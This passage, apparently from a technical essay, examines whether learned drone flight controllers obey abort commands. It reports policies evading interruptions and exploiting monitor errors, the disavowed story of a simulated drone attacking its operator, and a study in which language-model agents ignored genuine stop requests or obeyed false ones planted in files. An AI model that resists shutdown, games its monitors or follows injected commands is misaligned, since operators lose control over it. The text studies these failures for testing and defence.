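If training includes aborts, the policy may have some influence over how often they interrupt its flights, because shorter flights leave less time for an abort to arrive. Suppose an abort has a 1% chance of arriving in each second of a flight. It interrupts 9.6% of 10-second flights and 7.7% of 8-second flights. If aborted flights receive less reward, the policy has a small extra incentive to finish sooner.

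One remedy is a compensatory reward, an idea Orseau and Armstrong attribute to earlier work by Armstrong. If the critic predicts 7 more points when the abort arrives, the policy receives 7 points for stopping promptly and safely. The reward then gives the policy no incentive to seek or avoid aborts, as long as the critic's prediction is accurate.

A policy has more influence over aborts when a monitor triggers them because of how the drone flies. The policy can then avoid interventions by staying farther from the limits, which is what the designer wants, but it might also learn to exploit errors in the monitor. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier case in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter. A learned planner that chose whole routes would have more influence than a policy that only controls thrust and rotation, so the question deserves more attention for such planners.

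A well-known story about a military drone assumed that the drone had much greater influence. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that had learned to destroy missile sites, with a human giving final approval. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), he said that the drone attacked its operator for withholding approval and, after training penalised this, attacked a communication tower.

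The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of anything a trained policy has done. For a policy to learn this behaviour by trial and error, its simulator would have to include the operator and the tower, let the policy attack them, and give it more reward afterwards. A low-level flight policy's training has none of these features.

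### How often a learned controller obeys an abort

No published test appears to measure how often a learned flight controller obeys an abort command. The deck-landing tests measure retreats caused by the deck's motion or a monitor. Zhou and colleagues' 77% figure for correct stopping is for drones that had finished their instructions, and stopping at that point is a different skill from abandoning an unfinished task.

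Researchers have run large tests of this kind on language-model agents that carry out computer tasks. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks. They used six wordings and seven models, for 63,000 trials in all. The agents could check that a request came from an authorised operator. On the three sets of tasks, the agents failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials, and the highest rate for any one model on any one set was 11.7%.

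These rates don't apply to aircraft, but the method would suit a flight simulator. The failure rate varied with when the request arrived, but the pattern differed between sets. On one set, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of the task to 1.2% near the end. On another, they peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. A flight test that ordered every abort at the same point on the course could likewise miss the point where the controller fails most often.

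Biyani and colleagues also planted false stop requests in files that the agents read, and this time the agents could not check who had sent them. One model stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests, while the model that most often ignored genuine requests on those tasks stopped for none of them. An aircraft can avoid this trade-off if ordinary software verifies the sender before it switches on the policy's abort input.

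In the simulated part of a flight test, an engineer could order an abort at a random moment in each of 3,000 flights. If the policy obeyed every time, the engineer could be 95% confident that its failure rate for that mix of flights was below about 0.1%. At 1,500 steps per flight and the speed of Green and colleagues' training, the simulation would take about a minute on one graphics card.
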